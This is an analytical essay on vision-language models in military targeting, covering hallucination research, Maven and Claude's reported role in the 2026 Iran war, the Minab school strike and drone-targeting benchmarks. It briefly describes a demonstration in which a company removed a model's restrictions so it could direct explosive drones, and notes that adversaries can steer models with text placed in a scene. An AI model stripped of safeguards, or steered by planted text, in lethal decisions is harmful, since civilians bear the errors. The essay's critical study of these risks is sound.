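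Finally the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats:

p(y | I, p) = Π_t p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), I, p)

After "The man is loading", "rifles" and "pipes" might both have substantial probability. Whichever word the model picks becomes part of the input for every later word. If it picks "rifles", it is more likely to go on to mention fighters and resupply.

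The model's description might read, "A man is loading rifles into a pickup, probably to resupply fighters nearby." A camera can show the pickup. Calling the objects rifles is an identification, and the resupply is a guess about purpose, but the model produced all three by the same process. It also generated the word "probably" that way, so the word may not mark where observation ends and inference begins.

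### How background knowledge gets in

A VLM knows that farmers move irrigation pipes and that fighters use pickups from its training, not from the pixels. This knowledge comes first from the text that developers trained the language model on before it received any images. The image encoder has also learned from captions, so its vectors already reflect which things people tend to mention together.

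Qwen3-VL's training began with only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, while the encoder and the language model stayed unchanged. All the components were then trained together on about two trillion tokens. Part of the data covers named kinds of things, including animals, landmarks and vehicles. A language model wrote the captions for these, describing each thing's appearance, its surroundings and how it interacts with other objects or people. Prominent things were sampled more heavily than obscure ones, so the model was trained most on what is already well documented.

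Names are one way to reach this knowledge. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, adapted a VLM to recognise military vehicles in radar images. They changed the labels to match Wikipedia's spelling, such as "BMP-2" instead of "BMP2", because models are often trained on Wikipedia and they wanted to use what the model had already learned from it.

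Contextual reasoning depends on background knowledge. A human analyst also relies on knowing what farmers and fighters usually do, and when a picture is ambiguous, such knowledge may be the best evidence available.

### Why models describe things that are not there

Hallucination is fluent text that doesn't match the image. One cause lies in what training rewards. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images altogether. The difference in their training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is

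L_blind − L_best = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is what remains once the image is known too. The difference is the information the image adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, the answer to "Does the truck have a driver?" is yes in 99 of every 100 training examples. A model that ignores the image and gives "yes" a probability of 99% has an average loss only 0.08 bits per question higher than a model that reads the image perfectly. If yes and no were equally common, ignoring the image would add a full bit. So when answers are predictable from the question alone, training puts little pressure on a model to use the image.

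Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured this effect by replacing images with a plain grey one. In one small model trained without a pretrained image encoder, loss on pictures of documents fell by 0.83 nats (a unit of information) during training, but replacing the real image never raised it by more than 0.11. Nearly all of the improvement came from predicting the text better. With a pretrained encoder, the same language model made much more use of the images, as did the large encoder-free models they tested. The severity of the problem therefore varies between models, and a falling loss does not show how severe it is.

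Training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, according to Ahmed and colleagues, so training doesn't teach a model how to handle them. They suggest that the model answers as if it had been shown the most likely image for the question. That would explain the results of *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). *Mirage* tested leading models of late 2025 with questions about images that were not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time, with details such as licence plate numbers. When the questions were medical, the descriptions leaned towards disease, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to people collecting and captioning images because something in them is noteworthy. Asking which weapons the men are carrying might similarly bias a description towards weapons, though this is only an analogy.

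Background knowledge can also override an image that is present and clear. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) edited pictures of familiar things to give them an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored nearly perfectly on both. In about three quarters of their errors on the edited pictures, the models gave the normal number. They did worst when the researchers had removed a part, which matters when a model is asked whether something, such as a weapon, is missing.

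Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture of a parrot triggered the standard answer, not the word. An earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), raised counting accuracy by 21 percentage points by removing the backgrounds of images. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that the models' internal states contained part of the evidence for the right count, but the models made too little use of it.

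Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, looked for where this happens in the model. Each layer of a language model combines attention with a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time and stores much of the model's factual knowledge. They measured how far each component pushed the answer towards the truth in 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture. Attention helped about as much when the final answer was wrong (+0.8) as when it was right (+1.2). The feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 pushed strongly towards the truth when the answer was right (+8.4), but away from it when the answer was wrong (−3.5). This evidence is thin because it comes from one older model and only ten wrong answers.

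*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that hallucination may be partly separable from knowledge, so that one can be blocked without losing the other. Suppressing one pathway inside the models reduced false reports of objects by up to 76%, while overall accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. But *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that suppressing the language model's expectations can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous, as images of possible targets often are.

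Wang (2026) found in *DO-Bench* that larger models make better use of strong visual evidence but are not consistently less susceptible to misleading text.

A more direct remedy is to include the missing cases in training. When Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline blank and mismatched images, the rate of unsupported answers to such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the models then sometimes refused valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of a single model. Most remaining errors involved a mismatched image of the same kind as the correct one, which in military use could be yesterday's picture of the same road.

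### Models that output actions

A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction, as a VLM does, but outputs commands for a robot or vehicle. Flaherty writes in *Swarm control* that developers make one by fine-tuning a VLM on instructions matched with video and with records of how the machine moved. His example is Fury, a system from Scout AI that directs ground vehicles and drones. A user gives Fury an objective in ordinary language. Fury then draws up a plan, submits the plan for approval, assigns tasks to each vehicle and adjusts the plan as conditions change.

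The image and the instruction interact much as they do in a VLM, so the same background knowledge can affect the result. But a model that converts pixels directly into commands need not describe the scene in words. A supervisor could then check the plan beforehand and the movements afterwards, but would have no written account of how the model interpreted the scene.

### A target profile written as a sentence

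With an open-vocabulary detector or a VLM, a weapon's target profile can be a phrase, such as "a pickup truck carrying armed men", instead of a signature or a class on a detector's list.

A sentence may be less specific than the class label it replaces. Ramirez and colleagues captioned their radar images with phrases like "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank". The caption for the older T-62 differs only in the name, and the caption for a bulldozer also contains "tracked" and "medium".

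Writing a sentence is also much quicker than adding a class, which takes labelled images and retraining, both of which create occasions for review. An officer could type a new sentence during an operation and change it a minute later. Radford and colleagues saw that this freedom makes careless categories more likely, and that small changes of wording affect the results. CLIP could not tell from the word "crane" alone whether the user meant the machine or the bird, and "tank" is similarly ambiguous because it can mean an armoured vehicle or a farm's water tank. Putting a label into the phrase "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on a standard test by 1.3%.

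Testing becomes harder too. Engineers can measure a detector's errors on each of 38 classes, but they cannot test every sentence an officer might write, and a good result for one wording does not guarantee a good result for a paraphrase. Word order may have little effect on the matching. Ge and colleagues cite research in which contrastive models treat a sentence roughly as a bag of words. If so, "civilians fleeing from soldiers" and "soldiers fleeing from civilians" could produce similar scores, and adding "unless they are surrendering" might not exclude people who are surrendering.

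The biggest change is in what a target profile can mention. No heat signature represents hostile intent, but a user can type "insurgents preparing an ambush" and a vision-language model will return a score. The ICRC maintains that nobody can reduce assessments of status and intent to numbers for a target profile. The model does produce a number, by turning the phrase into a vector and computing how well an image matches it. But this score measures how closely the image resembles those that came with similar words in training, and people who wrote "insurgents" in a caption often had information that was not in the picture. The ICRC's objection therefore still applies, but it is easier to overlook because the profile is now worded like the legal question it is supposed to answer.

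A target description written as a sentence is easier to understand than a radar signature, but it is harder to predict what the model will match to it, especially because an adversary can affect the result by placing text in the scene. This is relevant to the ICRC's proposed ban, which covers unpredictable autonomous weapons.

### Where a boundary between seeing and reasoning survives

The boundary between perception and reasoning is clearest in a system built from separate parts, where a detector produces boxes and labels and a language model reasons about them. A person can inspect the detector's output and correct a wrong box before the language model starts reasoning. But a short list of labels omits most of the picture. According to *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026), developers are moving away from such designs because these designs lose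 details such as the spatial relations between objects.

A VLM with its own encoder has an internal boundary between the encoder and the rest of the model. The encoder's output, f_v(I), does not depend on the prompt, so the vectors are the same whether the user asks about farmers or fighters. In that respect the encoder resembles Pylyshyn's early vision, which beliefs cannot influence. However, language does influence the encoder during training. When the developers of Qwen3-VL trained all its parts together, errors in the model's text output also changed the encoder. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found that an encoder that excels at purely visual tasks learned more slowly as part of a VLM than one already aligned with language. The bigger obstacle to human control is that the encoder's output consists of vectors, and an analyst cannot read a thousand of them and notice an error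 such as a truck facing the wrong way.

*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs with a separate encoder remain dominant, but some recent models have none. The NEO-ov model, described in *From Pixels to Words* (2026), applies a simple conversion to image patches and words, then feeds both straight into one network. Google's Gemma 4 12B also has no encoder, according to Ge and colleagues.

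In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that the early layers of encoder-free models take over the job of processing the image, so something like an encoder develops anyway. They also predict that these models will catch up with models with encoders at about a thousandth of the computing power that developers now spend on a flagship model, though later on tasks that depend heavily on perception. In their design, image patches can draw on any text that precedes them, so a question placed before the picture can affect even the early processing of the image. This is much closer to Hanson's view of observation than to Fodor's.

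A VLM has no suitable internal point at which an officer could check what it perceived separately from what it inferred. Running an independent detector on the same image would help. Asking the VLM a second time for only visible shapes, positions and movements might also help, but the same language model would produce that answer, using the same learned associations about men and trucks.

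## Where have foundation models entered targeting, and what has happened?

Foundation models have entered targeting in three places. Language models inside decision-support systems read reports and answer officers' questions. Other models turn a written order into instructions for unmanned vehicles. Developers also want capable models to run on drones, where weight and battery power limit the computer. The evidence is uneven. The United States used a decision-support system on a very large scale in its 2026 war with Iran, while much of what the public knows about the other two uses comes from a company's demonstration and a research organisation's forecast.

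### Maven's two layers

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for labelling objects in drone video, has grown beyond object detection. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the programme from the Maven Smart System, a software platform that draws on the programme's detectors and many other sources. Most news reports call the platform Maven. Its main contractor is Palantir, a data-analysis company. Officers use it to see intelligence and order strikes on one screen, where they once needed eight or nine systems. By 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources.

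Maven's older layer is computer vision, which searches satellite and drone images and draws a yellow box around anything that might be a target. People then confirm or correct the labels. When a user selects a detection, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Maven covers every step of the targeting cycle, although a person still makes the formal decisions.

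Palantir added language models later, through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. During the Iran war the platform ran on Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on US classified networks. Palantir's documentation lists tools for asking questions about uploaded documents, setting up assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and building new functions around a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and work out courses of action.

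The division-of-labour proposals reserve some tasks for people, including interpreting intent. Suppose Maven's detectors have marked the same pickup truck on the same farm road every Tuesday for a month. A language model could combine those detections with an informant's report and generate an assessment for an officer that the truck probably supplies an armed group. The officer would still decide whether to strike, but would start from the model's interpretation.

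The language model doesn't need to look at images to do this. CSIS describes language models processing documents and the detectors' output, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude scans and summarises documents. This resembles the design with a separate detector and language model, so we can learn little from the use of Claude in Iran about how well a vision-language model interprets a scene.

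Claims about the gain in speed are large and hard to check. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* who credited computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and language models with making it another five times faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but these figures measure only speed and output. A smaller cell also has fewer people who might know that a building has changed hands.

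### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Planners had put many fixed sites on their lists years before the war, so this interval doesn't measure how long anyone had to consider each target. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators get very little time to review what the system gives them. He added that design flaws can easily cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

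Sources disagree about how much of this was Claude's work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while CSIS links that number to Maven as a whole. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. Albergotti says the platform can suggest targets and Claude is one of several things that feed it. The narrower descriptions of Claude's role seem more plausible, partly because US target lists for Iran are much older than Claude, and partly because people can easily credit a famous model with everything the surrounding software does. None of these accounts shows which suggestions, if any, came from Claude.

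Claude may no longer be part of Maven. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and other AI companies have agreed to supply models for classified networks. Maven itself looks permanent. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon directed that it become a program of record, which gives it stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already used it.

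### An order to destroy a blue truck

Fury, the Scout AI system that Flaherty describes, uses language models to command machines as well as to advise people. Will Knight's WIRED article *This Defense Company Made AI Agents That Blow Things Up* (2026) describes a demonstration at a military base in California. The company gave Fury a self-driving ground vehicle, two drones with explosive charges, and a written order. The order was to send the vehicle to a checkpoint, use the two drones to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield, and confirm the result.

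An open model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) interpreted the order. Scout AI had removed the model's restrictions. The model sent instructions to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones, and these directed simpler software that drove and flew them. The vehicle drove down a dirt road, stopped and released the drones. After they found the truck, which was empty, the model on one drone ordered it to fly at the truck and set off the charge.

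The demonstration shows that such a chain of models can carry out a plan from start to finish. It was a weak test of contextual reasoning, because whoever wrote the order had already decided that the truck was a target and had given its colour and position. The models had to plan, divide the work and recognise a blue truck, but they didn't have to work out who owned it or what it was for, or respond to a change such as a driver climbing in as the drone approached. A single success also doesn't show how often the models would have chosen the wrong truck if there had been two.

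It is also hard to say who selected the target. A person chose one particular truck, which looks like the deliberate choice Sharkey wants, but did so by giving a description that a model on the drone then matched to an object. A supervisor can reject Fury's plan only before the drone has detected anything. If nobody has to confirm the match afterwards, the system comes close to the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, with a target profile written in ordinary English.

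### What fits on a drone

Scout AI's use of a large model to direct small ones on the vehicles reflects a general constraint. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines whether general-purpose models could run drones where an enemy disrupts communications. It finds that these models cannot yet match human drone operators.

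Speed is part of the problem. Large models can make complex decisions that depend on context, though their reliability in varying conditions has not yet been demonstrated. They are also too slow for many tasks. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 40 metres in that time. Small models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the decisions a real battlefield requires.

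Memory is another limit. The space needed just to store a model's parameters is

M = N × b / 8

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits used for each, and M is in bytes. At four bits, which is a compressed format, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 5 gigabytes and one with 100 billion needs 50. A model with a trillion would need 500. A chip that can run a more capable model is also heavier, costs more and uses more power, and a small drone has little weight or power to spare.

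GovAI estimates that, if current hardware limits and efficiency trends hold, models as capable as today's frontier models won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years. This estimate covers only fitting a model on board. GovAI adds that using one effectively would also require progress in speed and in performance on a drone's tasks.

In the meantime, GovAI expects armed forces to run their most sophisticated models on remote computers or on a few large, expensive aircraft, and to give mass-produced drones more limited models. An enemy can jam a drone's link to a remote model just as it can jam the link to a human operator. A drone that loses its connection may therefore lose its supervisor and its best model at once, and have to rely on a small model that is worse at interpreting context.

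GovAI thinks armed forces will probably field less robust systems anyway, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly troops. It advises the Pentagon to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions. It also notes that leading American companies keep their models' parameters private and restrict misuse, while the best open models are Chinese. A developer who wants to modify a model and run it on a drone may have to choose between a Chinese model and a weaker American one.

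### The Minab school strike

The best-known failure of the Iran campaign was the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, which did not involve autonomous drones. At least two missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February, a few hours into the war, when staff had just begun phoning parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian harm, gathered accounts from survivors and relatives. One teacher said the second missile struck less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said the second missile hit the area around the prayer room, where staff had taken pupils for protection.

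Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. The prosecutor of Minab County announced the count of 156 in April, after DNA testing, replacing an earlier official toll of 168. It includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has recorded the names of at least 157 dead, including 123 children. The higher figures mostly date from the first weeks. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in March that Iranian authorities had told The New York Times the attack killed at least 175 people, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165. The lower counts are probably more accurate because investigators compiled them from individual names.

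President Trump at first blamed Iran. Video then showed a Tomahawk missile hitting the military compound beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US government has still not formally accepted this finding. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

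### A base that had become a school

In 2013 the school building was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The New York Times found further changes in satellite images. The watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. The school had also had an online presence for years, including dozens of photographs of its pupils.

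The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the military's main target database, still had the building coded as a military target. CENTCOM officers used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

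One analyst noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its database entry.

Old images alone may not explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence was up by 2016, and *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV, relays a US report that commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. If those dates are right, even the outdated imagery probably contained the evidence, but someone had to look at it and ask whether the building was still part of the base. That contextual reasoning is much easier than working out whether a man beside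 a truck means to fight.

Several checks should have prompted the question. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally go over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can send anything odd to software that compares satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is also unclear whether it used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

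The Pentagon also had specialists whose work included this kind of check. They helped commanders confirm that targets were military and drew up lists of places not to strike, including schools. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams by 90%. Wes Bryant, who had advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until the previous year, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. He said the imagery and data a targeter receives are only the start of the work.

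Some commanders may have known that the information was old. CNN reported, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

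### People or software?

In the first days after the strike, many critics blamed AI, but Albergotti reported on 18 March that human error was responsible. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that human analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. He argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information, and that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. His argument concerns what software could have found if someone had used it to check. Researchers have since tested models on satellite images of Minab.

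The emphasis had changed by September 19, when US media reported, according to CCTV's summary, that Pentagon investigators attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

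These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake by leaving the entry unchanged for years after the building became a school. Maven's part, as far as the reports go, was that some staff relied on it for a check it did not make. None of the reports says that a language model misread a picture of the school or that Claude proposed it as a target. The strike is therefore poor evidence about how accurate such models are, and it neither supports nor weakens the capacity premise.

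The staff's expectation was mistaken but understandable. In documentation quoted by CSIS, Palantir promises users "a live, synchronized view" of the battlefield. On such a map, an aircraft's position may be seconds old while the label on a building beside it is ten years old. Unless the screen clearly marks the difference, a busy officer can easily assume both are current.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 15 October, which said that the inquiry had been almost finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. The claim about overreliance therefore comes from officials speaking to reporters. Outsiders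 cannot yet check how many people expected Maven to catch old data, or whether any of them worked on the Minab target.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. According to Crust News, the mission also held that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

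### The changes to Maven

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, says the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. CENTCOM has added more open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

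Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building, a person has to change the entry, and someone who works from the database without Maven may never see the flag. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to another such error.

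With these changes, software does more of the contextual work. The ICRC says a human must answer questions such as whether a building has a military use, and Maven now helps to answer that one. This is a sensible response to Minab, where there was plenty of evidence and a simple comparison might have saved the school. But it also gives staff a better reason to believe that Maven will warn them about old data, and that belief reportedly contributed to the strike.

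### Who was supposed to check the context?

At Minab, judgment came before perception, the reverse of the order most proposals expect. More than a decade earlier, someone had classified the building as military, correctly at the time, and the classification was stored in a database. By February 2026, the people planning strikes received it as data, in the same form as a set of coordinates. The crew in Uruzgan also passed on labels that contained part of the judgment, but they did so within minutes, whereas the people who had labeled the building at Minab were no longer there to question.

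An arrangement like this makes it easy for each party to assume that another has checked the context. Some staff thought Maven would catch outdated entries. Palantir considered data quality someone else's responsibility. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about the database's flaws, a spokesperson cited its analysts' thorough work in general terms. A government analyst had found the problem but recorded it where the people choosing targets would not see it.

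A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such assumptions can matter. Suppose Maven misses 20% of outdated entries, and staff who check for themselves also miss 20%. If both check and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. If staff check only what Maven flags, 20% are missed. If staff wait for flags from software that isn't checking for outdated entries, which is roughly what the September reports describe, all of them are missed. In practice, staff and software start from much of the same data, so their mistakes would be related and even two real checks would miss more than 4%.

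Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. He thinks whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

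CNN's report suggests that mistaken assumptions don't fully explain what happened. If senior commanders saw warnings that the intelligence was out of date and went ahead to save time, at least some of them were not relying on anyone else to have checked it, and better software would have given them another warning to bypass. The published accounts don't show whether these commanders and the staff who trusted Maven were dealing with the same targets.

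The law is clearer than the arrangement was about who must verify a target: the attacker must, and cannot transfer that duty to a contractor or a database. Palantir may have described its role fairly in its reply, but CENTCOM was still responsible for verification. To verify the target, someone at CENTCOM would have needed to know when the building's entry was last confirmed, and to have the time and authority to take it off the list until someone had checked again.

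## How accurately do these models read a battlefield scene?

Nobody outside the armed forces and their suppliers knows how often a vision-language model misreads real targeting imagery. Public tests rely on video games, computer-generated villages, radar images from the 1990s and satellite photographs of bases. Most test whether a model can identify the type of vehicle or site, and very few test whether it can tell what a person is doing, although the capacity premise depends mainly on that.

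### Fifty-five clips from a video game

The public test closest to a drone's work appears in *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University paper from February 2026. The paper tested four open VLMs small enough that a drone might carry them, using 55 ten-second clips recorded from a drone's viewpoint during matches of the video game Battlefield 6. Fifteen clips showed vehicles that detectors tend to mistake for tanks, such as army trucks and excavators. Twenty showed wrecked armour, ten showed working infantry fighting vehicles (IFVs, which carry troops and have lighter armour than tanks), and ten showed working main battle tanks.

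Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector, searched each clip for a "military tank", and the researchers passed the highest-scoring frame to a VLM. They had chosen only clips in which the detector found something. The VLM then had to judge whether the object was a tank, whether a vehicle was working or destroyed, or whether it was an infantry fighting vehicle (IFV) or a tank. In the models' names, "4B" means four billion parameters.

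| Model | Rejecting false targets (15 images) | Working or destroyed (40) | Correct on the 20 wrecks | Correct on the 20 working vehicles | IFV or tank (20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 97.5% | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 95% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80% | 47.5% | 80% | 15% | 55% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.3% | 70% | 100% | 40% | 70% |

Model family mattered more than size, since the smallest Qwen model beat the largest Gemma model on every task. Some models also erred mostly in one direction, which the averages don't show. Gemma3-12B recognised every wreck, but it also classified 12 of the 20 working vehicles as wrecks, often describing severe damage that wasn't there. It recognised all ten IFVs but also labelled six of the ten tanks as IFVs.

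The perfect scores for rejecting false targets don't show that the Qwen models would have confirmed a real tank. All 15 pictures showed something other than a tank, so a program that always answered "deny" would also have scored 100%. The models probably weren't doing that, since they told vehicles apart well in the other tasks.

Speed is a problem too, since Qwen3-VL-8B took about 11 seconds per image on a laptop in the damage task.

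### The same reports for every model

In the second half of the study, Barkley and colleagues tried to find out why a model fails. They built five scenarios, each with a working tank, a truck and a wrecked tank. A model first acted as a scout and wrote a short report on each image. The same model, with its memory cleared and no access to the images, then read the three reports and chose where to send a single anti-tank drone. The right choice was always the working tank.

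The researchers then repeated the exercise with one change. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had described the scenes accurately, now wrote the reports for every model. If a model had chosen badly because it misread the scenes, accurate reports should correct its choices.

| Model | Correct choices with its own reports | Correct choices with the shared reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
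| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Gemma3-12B | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

Gemma3-12B misread the scene but could choose the right target. In one scenario it reported a working T-64 tank as destroyed, but it chose correctly once it received an accurate report. Accurate reports did not improve Gemma3-4B's choices. Given an accurate report of a working T-72, it sent the drone to a truck instead and justified this by citing an overturned American tank that appeared in none of the reports.

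This is useful evidence on the separability premise. The models could fail at describing a scene and at choosing a target independently, and written reports were enough to tell the two failures apart. An armed force that tested only the final choice would have learned that both Gemma models chose badly, but not that one of them needed better perception.

The choice itself was very easy, though. The prompt specified that everything detected was hostile, that a working tank posed the greatest threat, and that wrecks and trucks mattered less. The reports already contained the words "operational" or "destroyed", so a model only had to match those words to the prompt's ranking. The task didn't require it to consider civilians or question whether a target was lawful. Barkley and colleagues reasonably call this tactical reasoning, but it isn't the contextual reasoning that the ICRC wants people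 to do.

### What fifteen out of fifteen proves

Fifteen correct answers out of fifteen sounds like certainty, but a model that is wrong fairly often can get fifteen right by luck. If its true accuracy is p, the chance of fifteen correct answers in a row is p¹⁵. A standard 95% interval leaves out the values of p that would make such a run less than 2.5% likely:

p¹⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/15) ≈ 0.78

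The result is compatible with any true accuracy from about 78% to 100%. At the bottom of that range, the model would accept more than one in five false targets. To show by this method that accuracy is at least 99%, a tester would need about 370 correct answers with no errors.

The five scenarios prove even less. Five out of five gives an interval of about 48% to 100%. As for the effect of the shared reports, suppose the source of the reports made no difference, so that any change in a result was as likely to be for the better as for the worse. Gemma3-12B's four changes would then all be improvements one time in 16, and Gemma3-4B's two changes would both be for the worse one time in four. The rise from 20% to 100% is therefore suggestive, while the fall from 40% to 0% could easily be chance. (The imaginary American tank is better evidence against Gemma3-4B than the percentage is.)

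These intervals account only for chance in the choice of clips, not for the difference between game footage and real camera footage, and game designers presumably want players to recognise a tank at a glance. Barkley and colleagues infer from their results that a model trained on classified images would likely achieve "military grade reliability", which is possible but can't be shown with 55 clips.

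### Real footage, radar and satellites

Accuracy on real footage varies widely from one video to another. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO used a relative of CLIP to sort vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine into types such as armoured personnel carrier and military truck. The model, which had no special training for the task, was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. The researchers attribute the variation to video quality. An officer who doesn't know which kind of video he has therefore couldn't rely on an average of the three.

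Alblas and colleagues point out that military equipment is scarce in VLM training data. Vehicles in operational footage are also often small, blurred, camouflaged or partly hidden. Because the videos were public, the model may have been trained on these same images, in which case its real accuracy would be even lower.

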